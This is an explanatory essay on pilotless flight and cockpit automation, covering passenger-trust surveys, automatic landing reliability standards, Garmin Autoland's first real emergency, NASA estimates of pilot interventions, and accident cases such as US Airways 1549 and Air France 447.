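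The nine accounts varied the size of the discount, the years of safe cargo flights, the airline's openness about safety and the aircraft's ability to cope with emergencies. People who read about the largest discount, 35 per cent, were less willing to fly than those offered 15 per cent. The account cannot have caused this difference, because the same pattern appeared in the answers people gave before they read about any discount. The groups probably differed by chance, although Vance and colleagues suggest that passengers might take a large discount as a sign of poor safety. The survey provides very little evidence about what would change passengers' minds.

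A survey question also leaves out most of what goes into buying a ticket. A traveller chooses between specific flights, prices and times, and might take a pilotless flight because it is the only one that arrives in time for a wedding. Someone who tells UBS that no discount would be enough has not yet seen the two fares side by side. UBS estimated that American fares might fall by about a tenth, so real discounts might tempt fewer people than the hypothetical 50 per cent discount that some researchers have put to respondents.

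By the time an airline could sell such a flight, a regulator would have certified the aircraft, cargo versions might have flown for years, and other passengers would have gone first. The jump from 23 to 78 per cent in the Kingston study suggests that a good record could persuade many people who now say no. A crash in the early years could have the opposite effect, and so could seeing an empty cockpit while boarding, an experience that online questionnaires don't reproduce.

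Families and colleagues often travel together, and one person who refuses to fly without a pilot may decide for the whole group, so the percentage of willing individuals differs from the percentage of seats an airline could fill. But an airline doesn't need a majority. If 23 per cent of passengers really were willing, that might be enough to fill pilotless flights on a busy route where everyone else could still choose a flight with a pilot, though it would not be enough if the airline removed the pilots from every flight.

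## Automatic landing in fog and in an emergency

A British European Airways Trident from Paris made the first automatic landing on a commercial passenger flight at Heathrow in June 1965, and by 1980 Tridents had made more than 50,000 in service. The airline wanted the equipment because fog could close Heathrow for days at a time. A crew still supervises every automatic landing, so these landings do not test flying without pilots. But automatic landing has a written reliability standard and a long record, which we can compare with how people feel about it.

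### From the radio beam to the runway

The instrument landing system at an airport transmits two radio beams. The localizer marks the centre line of the runway, and the glideslope marks a descent path of about three degrees. Receivers on the aircraft measure how far it is from each beam, and the autopilot steers to reduce that distance while an automatic throttle holds the speed. When the crew arms the system, the flight computers test themselves and their sensors. If one is faulty, a message warns the crew that the aircraft can fly the approach automatically but cannot land itself.

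Errors become harder to correct as the aircraft descends. On a three-degree path, an aircraft is about 6,000 feet from touchdown at a height of 300 feet, and about 2,000 feet from it at 100 feet. At 180 knots, the aircraft travels about 3,000 feet during a small sideways correction that takes ten seconds. There is room for this correction at 300 feet but not at 100, so the aircraft has to be almost exactly lined up with the runway by 100 feet.

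The first British automatic landing systems used a single autopilot. *Blind Landing* (Charnley, 1959) described one that Charnley's Blind Landing Experimental Unit had tested in all weathers. It followed radio beams for most of the approach, then used a magnetic cable laid along the runway and a radio altimeter, which measures height by bouncing radio waves off the ground. Charnley concluded that the system landed more precisely than human pilots. But precision is little help if the equipment fails just above the runway, and a system with only one autopilot has no second one to compare its output with.

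Airliners use two or three autopilots for automatic landings. The Trident had three channels working in parallel, and if one disagreed with the other two, they disconnected it. This works as long as two channels don't fail in the same way at the same time. EASA's *Certification Specifications for All Weather Operations* (2003) distinguish between fail-passive and fail-operational systems. When a fail-passive system fails, it stops without disturbing the aircraft's path, and the pilot takes over. A fail-operational system can complete the landing with the equipment that still works, such as two autopilots out of three. After a further failure, the pilot would have to fly.

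The crew decides whether to continue the approach. By the decision height, a pilot must have seen enough of the runway or its lights to judge that the aircraft is in the right place. Otherwise the crew must break off the approach and climb away, which is called a go-around. In the thickest fog, some aircraft may land with no decision height, so the pilots don't need to see the runway before touchdown.

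Fail-operational systems for the lowest approaches also have an alert height of at least 100 feet. If a required part fails above the alert height, the crew goes around or switches to a higher decision height. If it fails below, they carry on, because the remaining equipment can land the aircraft. The designer may suppress the warning below that height, provided the crew doesn't need to act on it and can find out about the failure afterwards.

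At about 50 feet, the computers begin the flare, raising the nose and closing the throttles so that the aircraft settles onto the runway. During the rollout, the autopilot uses the rudder to follow the localizer along the runway while automatic brakes slow the aircraft. The rudder becomes less effective at low speed, and a pilot usually takes over and steers with the nose wheel.

Once the aircraft is established on the final approach path, the pilots cannot adjust that path with the autopilot engaged. They can let it land, order a go-around, or disconnect it and fly by hand. Designers have to guard against equipment faults and also against undertrust, which could lead pilots to disconnect a working autopilot. EASA requires that, in normal conditions, the system make no unusual movements that might cause a pilot to take over. If there is a separate guidance display as a backup, a fault in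 the display must not lead the pilot to switch off a working autopilot.

### How safe the landing has to be

Under the European rules, automatic landing must be at least as safe as manual landing, and a manufacturer may not make it look safer by factoring in how rarely airlines use it. The European Commission cites estimates that about 1 per cent of commercial flights land automatically. Suppose a system crashed once in 100,000 automatic landings. Averaged over all landings, that would be one crash in ten million, but passengers landing automatically in fog would face 100 times that risk.

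The British target was that an automatic landing system should cause no more than one accident in ten million landings. Howard (1992), in *Breaking through the 10⁶ barrier*, cites a paper on the reliability of automatic landing equipment that he and G. S. Bishop wrote for Britain's Air Registration Board in March 1960. The board issued draft requirements the following year.

Regulators derived numbers of this size from the accident record of existing aircraft. If crews landing by hand had one fatal accident in a million landings, for instance, a target of one in ten million would make the machine ten times safer. The International Federation of Airworthiness describes similar reasoning for aircraft systems in general, measured per flight hour. In the 1970s there were about four accidents per million hours from all causes, and about a tenth of them involved aircraft systems, or four per ten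 million hours. Regulators wanted to do better, so they set the limit at one per ten million hours. Other accounts start from one serious accident per million hours and also attribute a tenth to aircraft systems, which gives the same limit without requiring any improvement. The limit is therefore a round number near the historical record rather than a precise measurement of acceptable risk.

An engineer designing one component needs a lower failure limit than the one for the whole aircraft. *Difference between software reliability and astrology* (Ladkin, 2024) quotes a 1982 book by Lloyd and Tye, published by the British CAA, which assumes that an aircraft type might have as many as 100 system failures that could each be catastrophic. If each has a probability of one in a billion per hour, the total is 100 × 10⁻⁹ = 10⁻⁷, or one in ten million per hour. The one-in-a-billion standard that the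 Kingston researchers cited for airliners therefore applies to each catastrophic failure, rather than to the whole aircraft.

Lloyd and Tye wanted catastrophic failures to happen "virtually never" in the life of a fleet. Under the old limit of one per ten million flight hours, a hundred aircraft that each fly 3,000 hours a year would have one about every 33 years. But fleets have grown, and Ladkin puts the number of Boeing 787s in service at 1,115. At 3,000 hours a year each, a fleet of that size would have a catastrophic failure about every three years if it only just met the old limit.

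EASA's *CS AWO.B.CATIII.121 General* (2022) sets different limits for landing equipment depending on what happens after a failure. A fail-passive system may lose automatic control below the decision height at most once in a thousand approaches. For a fail-operational system, total loss below the alert height must be "extremely remote", which in European certification means a probability of about one in ten million per flight hour or less. Wrong guidance is more dangerous than lost guidance because the autopilot may follow it into the ground. For satellite-based landings in low visibility, the *GBAS CAT III L1 Safety Assessment Report* limits the risk of erroneous guidance to one in a billion per landing.

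A failure limit of once in a thousand landings is tolerable only because a pilot can take over. If a fail-passive system failed that often and the overall target were one accident in ten million landings, pilots could mishandle at most one takeover in 10,000, and they would have only a few seconds before reaching the ground. EASA requires manufacturers to show that a pilot can go around after such a failure without exceptional skill, alertness or strength, typically through about ten test go-arounds and some simulator work. Ten go-arounds are too few to measure a human error rate of one in 10,000. The safety of a fail-passive landing therefore depends on pilots whose reliability is less certain than the equipment's.

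The aircraft must also land in the right place. EASA's *CS AWO.A.ALS.106 Performance demonstration* (2022) allows a one-in-a-million chance that the aircraft will touch down less than 60 metres past the start of the runway, and the same chance that it will touch down more than 823 metres past it. The limit is also one in a million for landing with the outer wheels more than 21 metres from the centre line. On a standard runway 45 metres wide, 21 metres out is a metre and a half from the edge. The limit for a wing tip, engine or propeller touching the ground first is one in ten million. Each limit is ten times higher when one condition, such as the aircraft's weight, is at its worst.

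Manufacturers typically make about 100 test landings, far too few to demonstrate probabilities like these. If something has not happened in *n* independent trials, we can be 95 per cent confident that its probability is below about 3/*n*. A hundred landings without a failure therefore show only that the failure rate is below about 3 per cent, and it would take about three million to show that it is below one in a million. Even if all of the Tridents' 50,000 landings had been safe, they would have shown only that the risk was below about one in 17,000. Manufacturers use the test flights to check a simulation, then use the simulation to estimate the probability of rare events, so trust in the official figures has to rest largely on engineering analysis.

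The figures also apply only under certain conditions. According to the European Commission, automatic landing with radio beams requires crosswinds below 46 kilometres per hour and expensive ground equipment that few airports have, and nearby mountains can make the system unusable. Fog usually comes with calm air, which suits the autopilot. In gusty wind and good visibility, a pilot is often the better choice.

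### What passengers feel in the fog

Passengers trust the autopilot least in the conditions that engineers built automatic landing for. *From Fear to Trust*, the poster by Wynns and Amir that found people feel less safe with the autopilot on, presents four online studies from 2024. In a pre-test, 885 people rated how safe they would feel in 12 air-travel situations, each randomly assigned to descriptions that mentioned a human pilot, an autopilot, or neither. The answers fell into four groups, one of which covered the flight environment, such as night, fog and haze. People were most averse to the autopilot in low visibility and in night landings.

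The next two studies, with 1,191 and 1,240 people, used a single scenario of an airliner landing at night in fog. Wynns and Amir had preregistered both, putting their plans on record before collecting the data. People again felt less safe with the autopilot, and general anxiety, education and flying experience did not change the effect. Flying experience may not have mattered because a passenger can fly for decades without finding out which landings were automatic.

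This looks like undertrust, since human pilots have a poor record when they cannot see. The Flight Safety Foundation (1998) studied 287 fatal approach-and-landing accidents between 1980 and 1996. A disproportionate number happened at night, and a leading cause was crews descending below the decision height, or its equivalent, without seeing the runway. In 75 per cent of the accidents, crews either had no precision approach aid, such as an instrument landing system, or did not use one. This fits the view that pilots need help in the dark, although the percentage does not give the risk of landing without an aid, because it excludes flights that landed safely.

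However, Wynns and Amir's comparison between a pilot and an autopilot is somewhat artificial, because in dense fog the usual alternative to an automatic landing is to wait or fly to another airport. Someone who prefers a human pilot in that scenario may be imagining a manual landing that no airline would allow.

In the fourth study, 1,208 people read about the same foggy landing with a human pilot, an autopilot, or the two working as a team. The team description made people feel safer than the autopilot description did. Wynns and Amir used a mediation analysis to find out why. The team description lowered concern about an inattentive pilot by 0.444 compared with the autopilot description, and each additional point of concern was associated with a 0.366 drop in felt safety. Multiplying the two gives a gain in felt safety of about 0.16 through reduced concern.

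The poster also gives a figure of 0.226 for the link between the team description and felt safety. If this is the whole effect, concern about pilot inattention accounts for about 72 per cent of it. If it is what remains after subtracting the part due to that concern, the share is about 42 per cent. The diagram doesn't show which. A full paper would normally settle this, but the studies do not seem to have appeared as one. The result also has the same weakness as NASA's air-taxi analysis, because the researchers could not assign how concerned people were about inattention.

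Still, the result suggests that people who dislike the autopilot are partly worried about the pilot. They seem to take "the autopilot is landing the aircraft" to mean that the crew has stopped paying attention. The worry is reasonable even if that belief is wrong, because an inattentive crew would be dangerous during a fail-passive landing. Describing the pilot and autopilot as a team corrects the belief with accurate information, unlike the Ansys explanation that called most of a flight autonomous. But Wynns and Amir measured only how safe people felt, and the same description would presumably reassure passengers about a badly maintained autopilot too.

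### Pilots with a hand near the switch

Test pilots' trust in an automated aircraft also varies with the phase of flight, and they demand the most trust during landing. *Flight Testing an Optionally Piloted Aircraft* (Wang, Hou and colleagues, 2025) reviewed about 200 hours of tests in Canada between 2021 and 2023. The aircraft was a small two-seater that the company Ribbit had equipped to taxi, take off, cruise and land by itself, with a safety pilot on board or a remote pilot on the ground. Two test pilots and three engineers later reviewed cockpit videos and flight data and rated their trust from 0 to 1. They also rated how much trust they needed to leave the system alone. When this threshold exceeds their trust, the pilot takes over.

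The threshold was low during taxiing, but pilots sometimes took over because the system accelerated and braked more gently than they liked. It rose at take-off, and the pilot's hand hovered over the switch that disengages the system. A sudden nose-down movement just after lift-off alarmed pilots even when it was safe. EASA's rule against unusual movements is meant to prevent this kind of reaction. In the cruise, the system always held its path more precisely and gave a smoother ride than the test pilot, and trust slowly grew. The threshold was highest during landing, when the aircraft has to follow a precise path while losing speed close to the ground.

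On some flights, the aircraft had to rock back and forth so that engineers could measure its stability. The pilots accepted larger and faster movements when they were flying than when the system was, although they knew the system could control the aircraft more finely. They knew how reliable it was at this task but did not trust it accordingly, perhaps because violent motion is easier to tolerate when you are causing it yourself. Passengers never have that feeling of control, whether a human pilot or the system is flying.

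These results are closer to case notes than to an experiment. Only five people gave ratings, all after the flights, and five of the seven authors work for Ribbit. The participants also inferred their past trust partly from how often they had disengaged the autopilot and where their hands had been, so the ratings cannot independently explain those actions. The distinction between trust and threshold is still useful because it explains how a pilot can trust a system equally in two situations and take over in only one.

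### The King Air over Colorado

Airline crews choose to use automatic landing and prepare for it. Garmin, an aircraft electronics maker, sells a system for smaller aircraft that takes over in an emergency, when the pilot may be unable to fly. A passenger can start it with a button, or it can engage by itself. It then chooses an airport, plans a route around terrain and bad weather, contacts air traffic control, lands the aircraft, brakes to a stop and shuts down the engines.

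Garmin's Autoland was first used in a real emergency on 20 December 2025, with both pilots awake. As described in AIN's *King Air B200 Lands Safely after Garmin Emergency Autoland Activation*, they were flying a Beechcraft King Air, a twin-engined turboprop, out of Aspen, Colorado, without passengers. As it climbed through 23,000 feet, the cabin suddenly lost pressure, and both pilots put on oxygen masks. According to the operator, Buffalo River Aviation, the system engaged automatically when cabin pressure fell below a safe level, and it chose Rocky Mountain Metropolitan Airport near Denver.

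An automated voice then announced "pilot incapacitation" on the radio and predicted a landing in 19 minutes. Ryan Barstad, another pilot in the area, heard the message a couple of times. Then a man who seemed to be speaking through an oxygen mask came on the emergency frequency and reported the loss of pressure. After a few calls, Barstad heard no more from him. The airport's controller treated the King Air as an aircraft without a working radio, cleared it to land on any runway and kept other traffic away. It landed safely.

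The pilots could have disconnected the system but left it on. The operator said this was because they were in cloud, over mountains and in icing conditions, and didn't know why the cabin had lost pressure. The operator also described the system as "binary (all-or-nothing)". The pilots could not, for example, let it fly the aircraft while they chose the airport. They monitored the system, tried to communicate as far as it allowed, and were ready to take over if it malfunctioned.

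The operator said the pilots had acted under their emergency authority in section 91.3, the American rule that makes the pilot in command the final authority over the flight. On this account, leaving the system on was as much a command decision as switching it off would have been, and the captain would have been responsible for it if the aircraft had hit a mountain. The same would not be true of pilots who didn't know what the system was doing or couldn't stop it.

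From outside, though, observers can't tell whether a captain has decided to let the automation continue or has failed to decide anything. A reader who replied to Ryan in *Garmin Autoland Activation Was Crew Decision* suggested that fear and poor training may have incapacitated the pilots even though they were conscious. The reader argued that the aircraft spent ten minutes crossing the mountains at 18,000 feet without cabin pressure, when the crew could have turned west towards lower ground and descended sooner.

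An online comment is weak evidence, and its author was not in the cockpit. But the claim that the pilots made a deliberate choice comes from the operator, which has an interest in presenting its crew favourably. Ryan reports that the Federal Aviation Administration was investigating. The agency said the system had activated after the aircraft lost contact with controllers, whereas the operator mentioned only the loss of pressure. A recording of the pilots' conversation would help to show whether they weighed the alternatives at the time or only explained their inaction afterwards.

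The system also falsely announced by radio that the pilots were incapacitated, because it was designed for that case and did not check their condition. Detecting incapacitation is itself difficult. The controllers therefore had wrong information about who, if anyone, was in command. Their precautions were sensible, but the mistake could have mattered more in a busier area or if the pilots had suddenly taken over. The system could accurately have announced that it was flying the aircraft and that the pilots' condition was unknown.

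### One success in one attempt

The headline *Garmin's Autoland Passes First Real-World Test* (Daleo) is fair, but a single success is very weak evidence of how often the system would fail. A system that failed in nine out of ten emergencies would still have a 10 per cent chance of succeeding the first time. At the usual 95 per cent confidence level, one success rules out only failure rates above 95 per cent. Ten successes out of ten would lower that limit to about 26 per cent, and it would take 59 in a row to bring it below 5 per cent.

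*Garmin Autoland Tops 2,500 Aircraft* (Walsh, 2026) reports that by October 2026 the system was on more than 2,500 aircraft, nearly 250 of which had received it after delivery. It was available on more than 15 models. *More Than 2,500 Aircraft Now Equipped With Garmin Autoland* (Daleo, 2026) still counted only one recorded use in a real emergency. The installations show that buyers and manufacturers have confidence in the system, but years of flying without needing it don't test whether it can land in an emergency. At most, those flights test whether it engages when it shouldn't.

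Garmin's test flights are much stronger evidence than one success. The company made more than 600 test landings during development. If all of them succeeded, the failure rate in similar conditions is probably below about one in 200. But these were planned tests with a healthy pilot ready to take over, so they are weaker evidence of how the system would perform in an emergency with ice on the wings and an unexplained fault.

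How reliable the system needs to be also depends on whether anyone else can fly the aircraft. If the only pilot collapses and nobody else on board can fly, even a system that fails one time in ten is far better than nothing, and the passengers should press the button. The two King Air pilots could have flown the aircraft themselves, so leaving the system on was justified only if it was likely to do better than two trained people in oxygen masks. We can't know from its safe landing whether they would have managed just as well.

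## NASA's count of how often pilots step in

Human error plays a part in up to 80 per cent of aviation accidents, and supporters of pilotless flying often conclude that aircraft would be safer without pilots. *Human Performance Contributions to Safety in Commercial Aviation* (Holbrook, Stewart and colleagues, 2019) quotes an Uber paper on air taxis that named pilot error as a leading cause of deaths and recommended full autonomy "as quickly as possible". Holbrook and other NASA researchers have since calculated that pilots step in to manage a malfunction about 157,000 times for every accident that involves human error. Neither figure measures how many aircraft would crash if nobody were in the cockpit.

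### The flights missing from accident files

The 80 per cent is the top of the 70 to 80 per cent range that Holbrook (2021) gives for civil and military aviation together in *How Safety Thinking Impacts Safety Learning*. Not all of these errors are made by pilots, since the National Academies also count mistakes by maintenance staff and air traffic controllers as human error. For flight crews alone, *Quantifying Pilot Contribution to Flight Safety during Hydraulic Systems Failure*, by Kramer, Etherington and colleagues, cites over 60 per cent of fatal accidents in large transport aircraft. A pilot's mistake may be only one of several causes, so some of these aircraft might have crashed even without a pilot.

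A bigger problem is that accident files leave out the flights that pilots kept safe. Holbrook and colleagues compare this to a story about Allied bombers in the Second World War. The military wanted to add armour where returning aircraft had the most bullet holes. The statistician Abraham Wald said it should go where they had none, because aircraft hit in those places had not come back. Airline accident investigators have the opposite gap in their data, since they study the aircraft that were lost and rarely the ones that returned.

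Suppose there are ten accidents in a given number of flights, and pilot error causes eight of them. Pilots also prevent 50 accidents that automation alone would not have. Without pilots, there would be 52 accidents instead of ten. But if pilots prevent only three accidents, removing them would cut the total to five. Pilot error accounts for 80 per cent of accidents in both cases, so we can't infer from that percentage whether pilots prevent more accidents than they cause.

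Airlines collect a lot of safety data, but Holbrook and colleagues found that airlines' reporting systems are designed to record events that make flying less safe. Pilots told the researchers that they see adapting to routine disturbances as part of the job, so they do not report it. According to Kramer and colleagues, there is little or no quantitative data on how many accidents crews prevent.

### How the calculation works

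Holbrook uses Boeing's figures for jet airliners worldwide from 2007 to 2016, which show 244 million departures and 388 accidents, or about 629,000 flights per accident. Observers found that pilots managed malfunctions on 20 per cent of normal flights. Pilots therefore intervened on about 126,000 flights (0.20 × 629,000) for every accident. Human error played a part in 80 per cent of accidents, so pilots intervened on about 157,000 flights (126,000 ÷ 0.80) for every accident involving human error.

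Holbrook also sets out the totals for the whole decade:

| Did human action play a part? | Flights without an accident | Accidents |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | 48,799,922 | 310 |
| No | 195,199,690 | 78 |

The totals look more precise than they are, because they come from multiplying by round figures of 20 and 80 per cent. In the top row, "yes" means that pilots managed a malfunction if the flight had no accident, but that somebody made an error if it did. The table therefore doesn't show when a crew handled an emergency well but still lost the aircraft.

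In *The Unintended Consequences of Focusing on Human Error*, Holbrook and Null (2023) use the same table to argue that researchers have studied people's failures closely but have hardly studied their successes. They conclude that designers introduce unknown risks when they remove humans from a system without understanding what those humans contribute. The table supports this, but it doesn't show that pilots prevent 157,000 crashes for each one they cause.

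The ratio also depends heavily on how rare accidents are. Since 0.20 divided by 0.80 is a quarter, the ratio is a quarter of the number of flights per accident. If more reliable engines halved the accident rate, the ratio would double to about 314,000, even if pilots did nothing differently. If human error were involved in 70 per cent of accidents instead of 80, the ratio would be about 180,000.

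The NASA team called the calculation a "thought exercise" when presenting it to pilots in *The Important Data You Don't See* (2024), an article in the magazine of ALPA, the American pilots' union. *Understanding what goes well to deliver flight safety*, from the British pilots' union BALPA, repeats it without that warning, as an estimate of how often pilots "intervene" to "keep flights safe". BALPA adds that the true number is probably far higher, because the calculation covers only malfunctions. Pilots do also deal with storms, traffic and other people's mistakes. But both unions have an interest in keeping pilots in cockpits, and the ALPA article promotes the union's campaign against smaller crews.

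### Interventions and prevented crashes

The 20 per cent comes from a 2013 report by a working group of the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) and the aviation industry. Trained observers on 9,155 normal flights around the world recorded an aircraft malfunction as a "threat" on a fifth of them. Later descriptions are stronger. In 2019, Holbrook and colleagues wrote that a fifth of flights had malfunctions "requiring flight crew intervention", and in the 2024 article pilots "intervened to keep flights safe".

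The first change is reasonable because the FAA report states that crews must deal with malfunctions, but the second isn't, since dealing with a malfunction may mean only reading a checklist and switching to a backup. The observers' figure does not separate faults that could have destroyed the aircraft from those that were a nuisance.

Holbrook gives an example of an intervention from a pilot's confidential report. An Airbus began to descend below 24,000 feet while the crew were discussing a possible change of runway, and it did not respond to the panel pilots use to set the altitude. The crew stopped the descent at 23,600 feet, just as the controller called to ask about their altitude. Holbrook coded the report as showing both good behaviour, such as changing priorities to cope with the workload, and problems, such as distraction. An aircraft 400 feet too low might conflict with other traffic,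 but controllers and collision-avoidance equipment also protect against that, so stopping the descent may not have prevented an accident.

The FAA working group also found that malfunctions were a factor in 15 per cent of the 26 accidents it reviewed. Malfunctions occur on 20 per cent of normal flights, so one might expect them to figure in a higher percentage of accidents if they were very dangerous. The lower figure could mean either that crews handle the dangerous ones so well that few lead to accidents, or that few are dangerous in the first place. The two percentages are only roughly comparable, because the group chose accidents relevant to its study of automation, and because investigators apply a stricter test when naming a cause than observers do when noting a threat.

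Automation might handle some of the malfunctions that pilots now manage. Designers leave some tasks to the crew partly because a crew will be there, so current practice does not show what a pilotless aircraft would need a human to do. Such an aircraft could carry more backup equipment and run its own checklists. But the working group heard that failures without any checklist may be becoming more common, because manufacturers cannot test every combination of faults in highly integrated systems.

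The NASA figures can still show how good the automation would have to be. Suppose that removing pilots would have prevented all 310 accidents involving human error, an assumption that favours the automation. Pilots managed malfunctions on 48.8 million other flights. Removing them would have made flying more dangerous if the automation alone had had accidents on more than 310 of these flights, or about one in 157,000. To avoid that, it would have had to handle at least 99.9994 per cent of the malfunctions. This may be easy if nearly all of them are trivial, but very hard if even one in 10,000 needs a decision that nobody has programmed.

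To estimate lives saved, researchers would need to know how likely each kind of malfunction is to cause a fatal crash with pilots and with automation alone. They would multiply the difference by the number of flights affected and the number of deaths per crash, then subtract the deaths that pilots cause on other flights. The same count of interventions could mean that pilots saved about 488 aircraft over the decade, if automation alone would have lost one in 100,000 of the 48.8 million flights, or about five, if it would have lost one in ten million.

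Flight recordings could supply part of the evidence. Holbrook describes a NASA analysis of 1,000 flights, half of which were going too fast at 1,000 feet on the approach. An algorithm learned to recognise the warning signs, and the researchers looked for flights that showed those signs but did not end up too fast. On one, the pilot had acted early to control the speed. This comes closer to showing that a pilot prevented something, although going too fast at 1,000 feet is much less serious than crashing. For rare and serious failures, researchers would have to run the same emergencies in a simulator with pilots and with a specific automated system.

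### Simulated failures in a Boeing 737

NASA and the FAA ran an experiment to measure what pilots contribute, and one of its emergencies was the loss of reliable airspeed readings. Airliners measure airspeed with pitot tubes, forward-facing probes that sense the pressure of the oncoming air, and ice or an insect nest can block them. The displays and the automation may then both receive wrong data, and pilots can get simultaneous warnings that they are flying too fast and too slowly. Ice in the probes probably started the sequence that ended in the crash of Air France flight 447 in 2009.

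Backup sensors do not always help. Etherington, Kramer and colleagues describe an Airbus A320 that crashed off the French coast in 2008 in *Information Management to Mitigate Loss of Control Airline Accidents*. Two of its three angle-of-attack sensors, which measure the angle at which the air meets the wing, had frozen. The computers compared the three and rejected the one that was working, as could have happened with the Trident's three autopilots. The aircraft stalled during a test of its stall protection, and the crew did not regain control.

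Etherington, Collins and colleagues (2017), in *Quantifying Pilot Contribution to Flight Safety During an In-Flight Airspeed Failure*, examined how crews responded to an airspeed failure in a Boeing 737-800 simulator approved for airline training. Thirty-six pilots from five airlines, in 18 crews, flew a simulated route from Denver to Albuquerque past storms over the Rocky Mountains. The researchers varied the number of pilots available. Some crews had two pilots throughout. In others, one pilot was resting when the failure began and returned two minutes after the other called for help. In the third condition, one pilot flew alone.

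None of these conditions left the aircraft to its automation, so the experiment could measure the value of a second pilot but not of having a pilot at all. NASA later completed simulator studies between 2016 and 2019 that tested displays and checklists intended to help with airspeed failures. Etherington and colleagues concluded that such failures can confuse even highly skilled pilots trained for them. Most of the pilots also departed from a checklist because they did not understand one of its steps.

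Skilled pilots can often work out which airspeed reading is wrong by comparing it with the engine power and the angle of the nose. Passengers hope a pilot will supply this sort of judgement, but designers have partly automated it. Some modern aircraft can calculate a backup airspeed from other sensors.

*Quantifying Pilot Contribution to Flight Safety during Dual Generator Failure*, by Etherington, Kramer and colleagues, gives detailed results for six crews in each condition of another emergency in the experiment, the loss of both electrical generators. The cockpit went dark, and the battery then restored some of the instruments for at least 30 minutes. The autopilot, automatic throttle and weather radar no longer worked, so a pilot had to fly by hand until landing, at night and usually through storms.

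All 18 crews recognised the failure and landed. Crews with two pilots started the right checklist sooner. Crews in which one pilot had been resting took nearly four minutes longer on average, compared with about two minutes longer in failures that left the autopilot working. One lone pilot forgot to extend the flaps and landed at 200 knots instead of about 140, faster than the tyres were designed for. A crew whose second pilot had been resting landed too hard. Both aircraft ran off the side of the runway before the pilots steered them back. With six crews per condition, these incidents are only anecdotal, and how accurately crews followed the glideslope did not differ significantly between conditions.

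Having two pilots did not solve every problem. All but one of the 18 crews lost cabin pressure, and none managed the pressure effectively during the descent or understood how to restore it. Two aircraft left the runway, but all 18 flights would still be successes in a count of interventions.

The test could make automation look worse than necessary. It switched off the autopilot by design, so a 737 without pilots would certainly have crashed. But nobody would build a pilotless airliner whose flight controls depended on the same two generators and a 30-minute battery. The experiment shows that today's aircraft need pilots when the power fails, and leaves open whether a differently designed aircraft would.

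### US Airways flight 1549

On 15 January 2009, an Airbus A320 took off from LaGuardia airport in New York and hit a flock of geese at about 2,800 feet. Both engines lost almost all their thrust. The captain, Chesley Sullenberger, took over the controls from the first officer and started the auxiliary power unit, a small turbine in the tail that generates electricity. A controller offered him a runway at LaGuardia, and they discussed Teterboro in New Jersey. He decided he could reach neither airport and landed on the Hudson River, about three and a half minutes after hitting the birds. All 155 people on board survived.

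The National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates American air accidents, had pilots try to reach a runway in a simulator. They knew what would happen and turned towards an airport as soon as the engines failed. They landed successfully in eight of 15 usable attempts. The board also tried one return to LaGuardia after a 35-second delay, to allow for the time a real crew would need to recognise the problem and decide what to do, and that attempt failed.

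A single delayed attempt is weak evidence, but even the immediate turns failed nearly half the time, and an aircraft that fell short of LaGuardia could have crashed in a crowded part of the city. The board concluded, as quoted in the FAA report, that ditching "provided the highest probability that the accident would be survivable". The captain chose to ditch without the simulator results, and he had only one attempt.

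The trials also support an argument for automation. A computer might have detected the loss of thrust within a second or two, calculated how far the aircraft could glide, and turned at once. It might then have reached a runway that was too far away by the time a human had understood the situation. To do better than the captain overall, though, it would also have had to detect when no runway was within reach and choose the river, whereas Garmin's emergency system looks for an airport.

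The automation also helped the captain. The A320's flight computers stop the pilot from raising the nose so far that the wings stall. The aircraft was flying more slowly than he intended, and this protection was active for roughly the last 150 feet of the descent. It let him pull the control stick all the way back without stalling, although it also limited how far the nose would rise just before impact. According to the FAA report, the board found that the protection "played a positive role". The protection was available partly because the captain had started the auxiliary power unit, which kept the flight computers fully powered. The checklist for a double engine failure put that step much later, and the crew never reached it.

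The credit for those 155 lives would be hard to divide between the pilots and the computers. The captain chose the river and kept the protection working, and the protection helped him fly the aircraft onto the water. Chandra, Sparko and Kendra (2023) reviewed this accident and four others in *Flightcrew Response to Aircraft System Failures* and concluded that the experienced crews made well-reasoned and well-timed decisions. They call these conclusions somewhat speculative because the conclusions go beyond what the accident reports stated.

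This crew gets no credit in NASA's calculation. The airliner was destroyed in 2009, so the flight belongs among the 388 accidents, and the birds caused it rather than human error. If the table counted lives instead of flights, this flight would be one of the pilots' clearest successes.

Sarter, Panesar and Bhardwaj (2023), in *The Contributions of Human Operators to Safety and Risk Mitigation*, an FAA-sponsored study, analysed 14 other accidents in which crews prevented the worst outcome. In one, British Airways flight 38, both engines of a Boeing 777 lost power shortly before landing at Heathrow in 2008. The FAA working group quotes the British investigators' finding that the crew kept the aircraft under control, so it hit the ground with its wings level. Sarter and colleagues conclude that hidden hardware and software faults, and failures that designers did not anticipate, will probably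 continue to require human pilots. Their cases show that crews can save aircraft when such problems occur. But they chose only accidents in which the pilots had succeeded, so the cases cannot be used to estimate how often crews succeed. Collections of pilot errors have the same limitation because they leave out the successes.

### The record a replacement would have to match

Pilots and automation together produce the present safety record, and on an aircraft without pilots, automation would have to match it alone. BALPA cites a rate of one accident per 810,000 flights from 2018 to 2022, reported by the International Air Transport Association (IATA), the airlines' trade body. For 2024, IATA reported 1.13 accidents per million flights, or about one in 880,000, with seven fatal accidents in 40.6 million flights. These rates are not directly comparable with the one in 629,000 from Boeing's data,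 because IATA also includes propeller-driven airliners and defines accidents differently.

Most of these accidents kill nobody, so passengers may care more about the rate of fatal accidents. Holbrook and colleagues put the chance of being in a fatal accident on a passenger jet flight at one in five million. To be 95 per cent confident that a pilotless airliner was at least that safe, an airline would need about 15 million flights without a fatal accident. The world's airlines together make that many flights in four to five months, but a fleet making 1,000 flights a day would need 41 years. The first passengers would therefore have to trust simulations and engineering analysis. Passengers on automatic landings already do, but they have a crew to take over if the analysis is wrong.

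## Air France 447 and the handover from automation to crew

On 1 June 2009, an Air France Airbus A330 flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris crashed into the Atlantic, killing all 228 people on board. Its engines and flight controls were working. The aircraft had been cruising normally until ice probably blocked the probes that measure airspeed, which gave the pilots false readings for about a minute at most. The autopilot disconnected, and the two copilots in the cockpit lost control of the aircraft.

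### Four minutes and 23 seconds

Searchers took 23 months to recover the flight recorders from the seabed. The BEA, the French agency that investigates air accidents without assigning blame, used them to reconstruct the flight in its *Final Report On the accident on 1st June 2009* (2012).

The flight was long enough to need a third pilot so the crew could take turns resting. The captain was 58 and had nearly 11,000 flying hours. The copilot in the right seat, who was flying, was 32 and had 2,936 hours, 807 of them on this type of aircraft. The other copilot was 37 and had 4,479 hours on the type, more than the captain.

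| Time (UTC) | Event |
|---|---|
| 2:02 | The captain leaves for his rest as the aircraft nears a belt of equatorial storms |
| 2:08 | The copilots turn 12 degrees left, probably to avoid storms on the radar |
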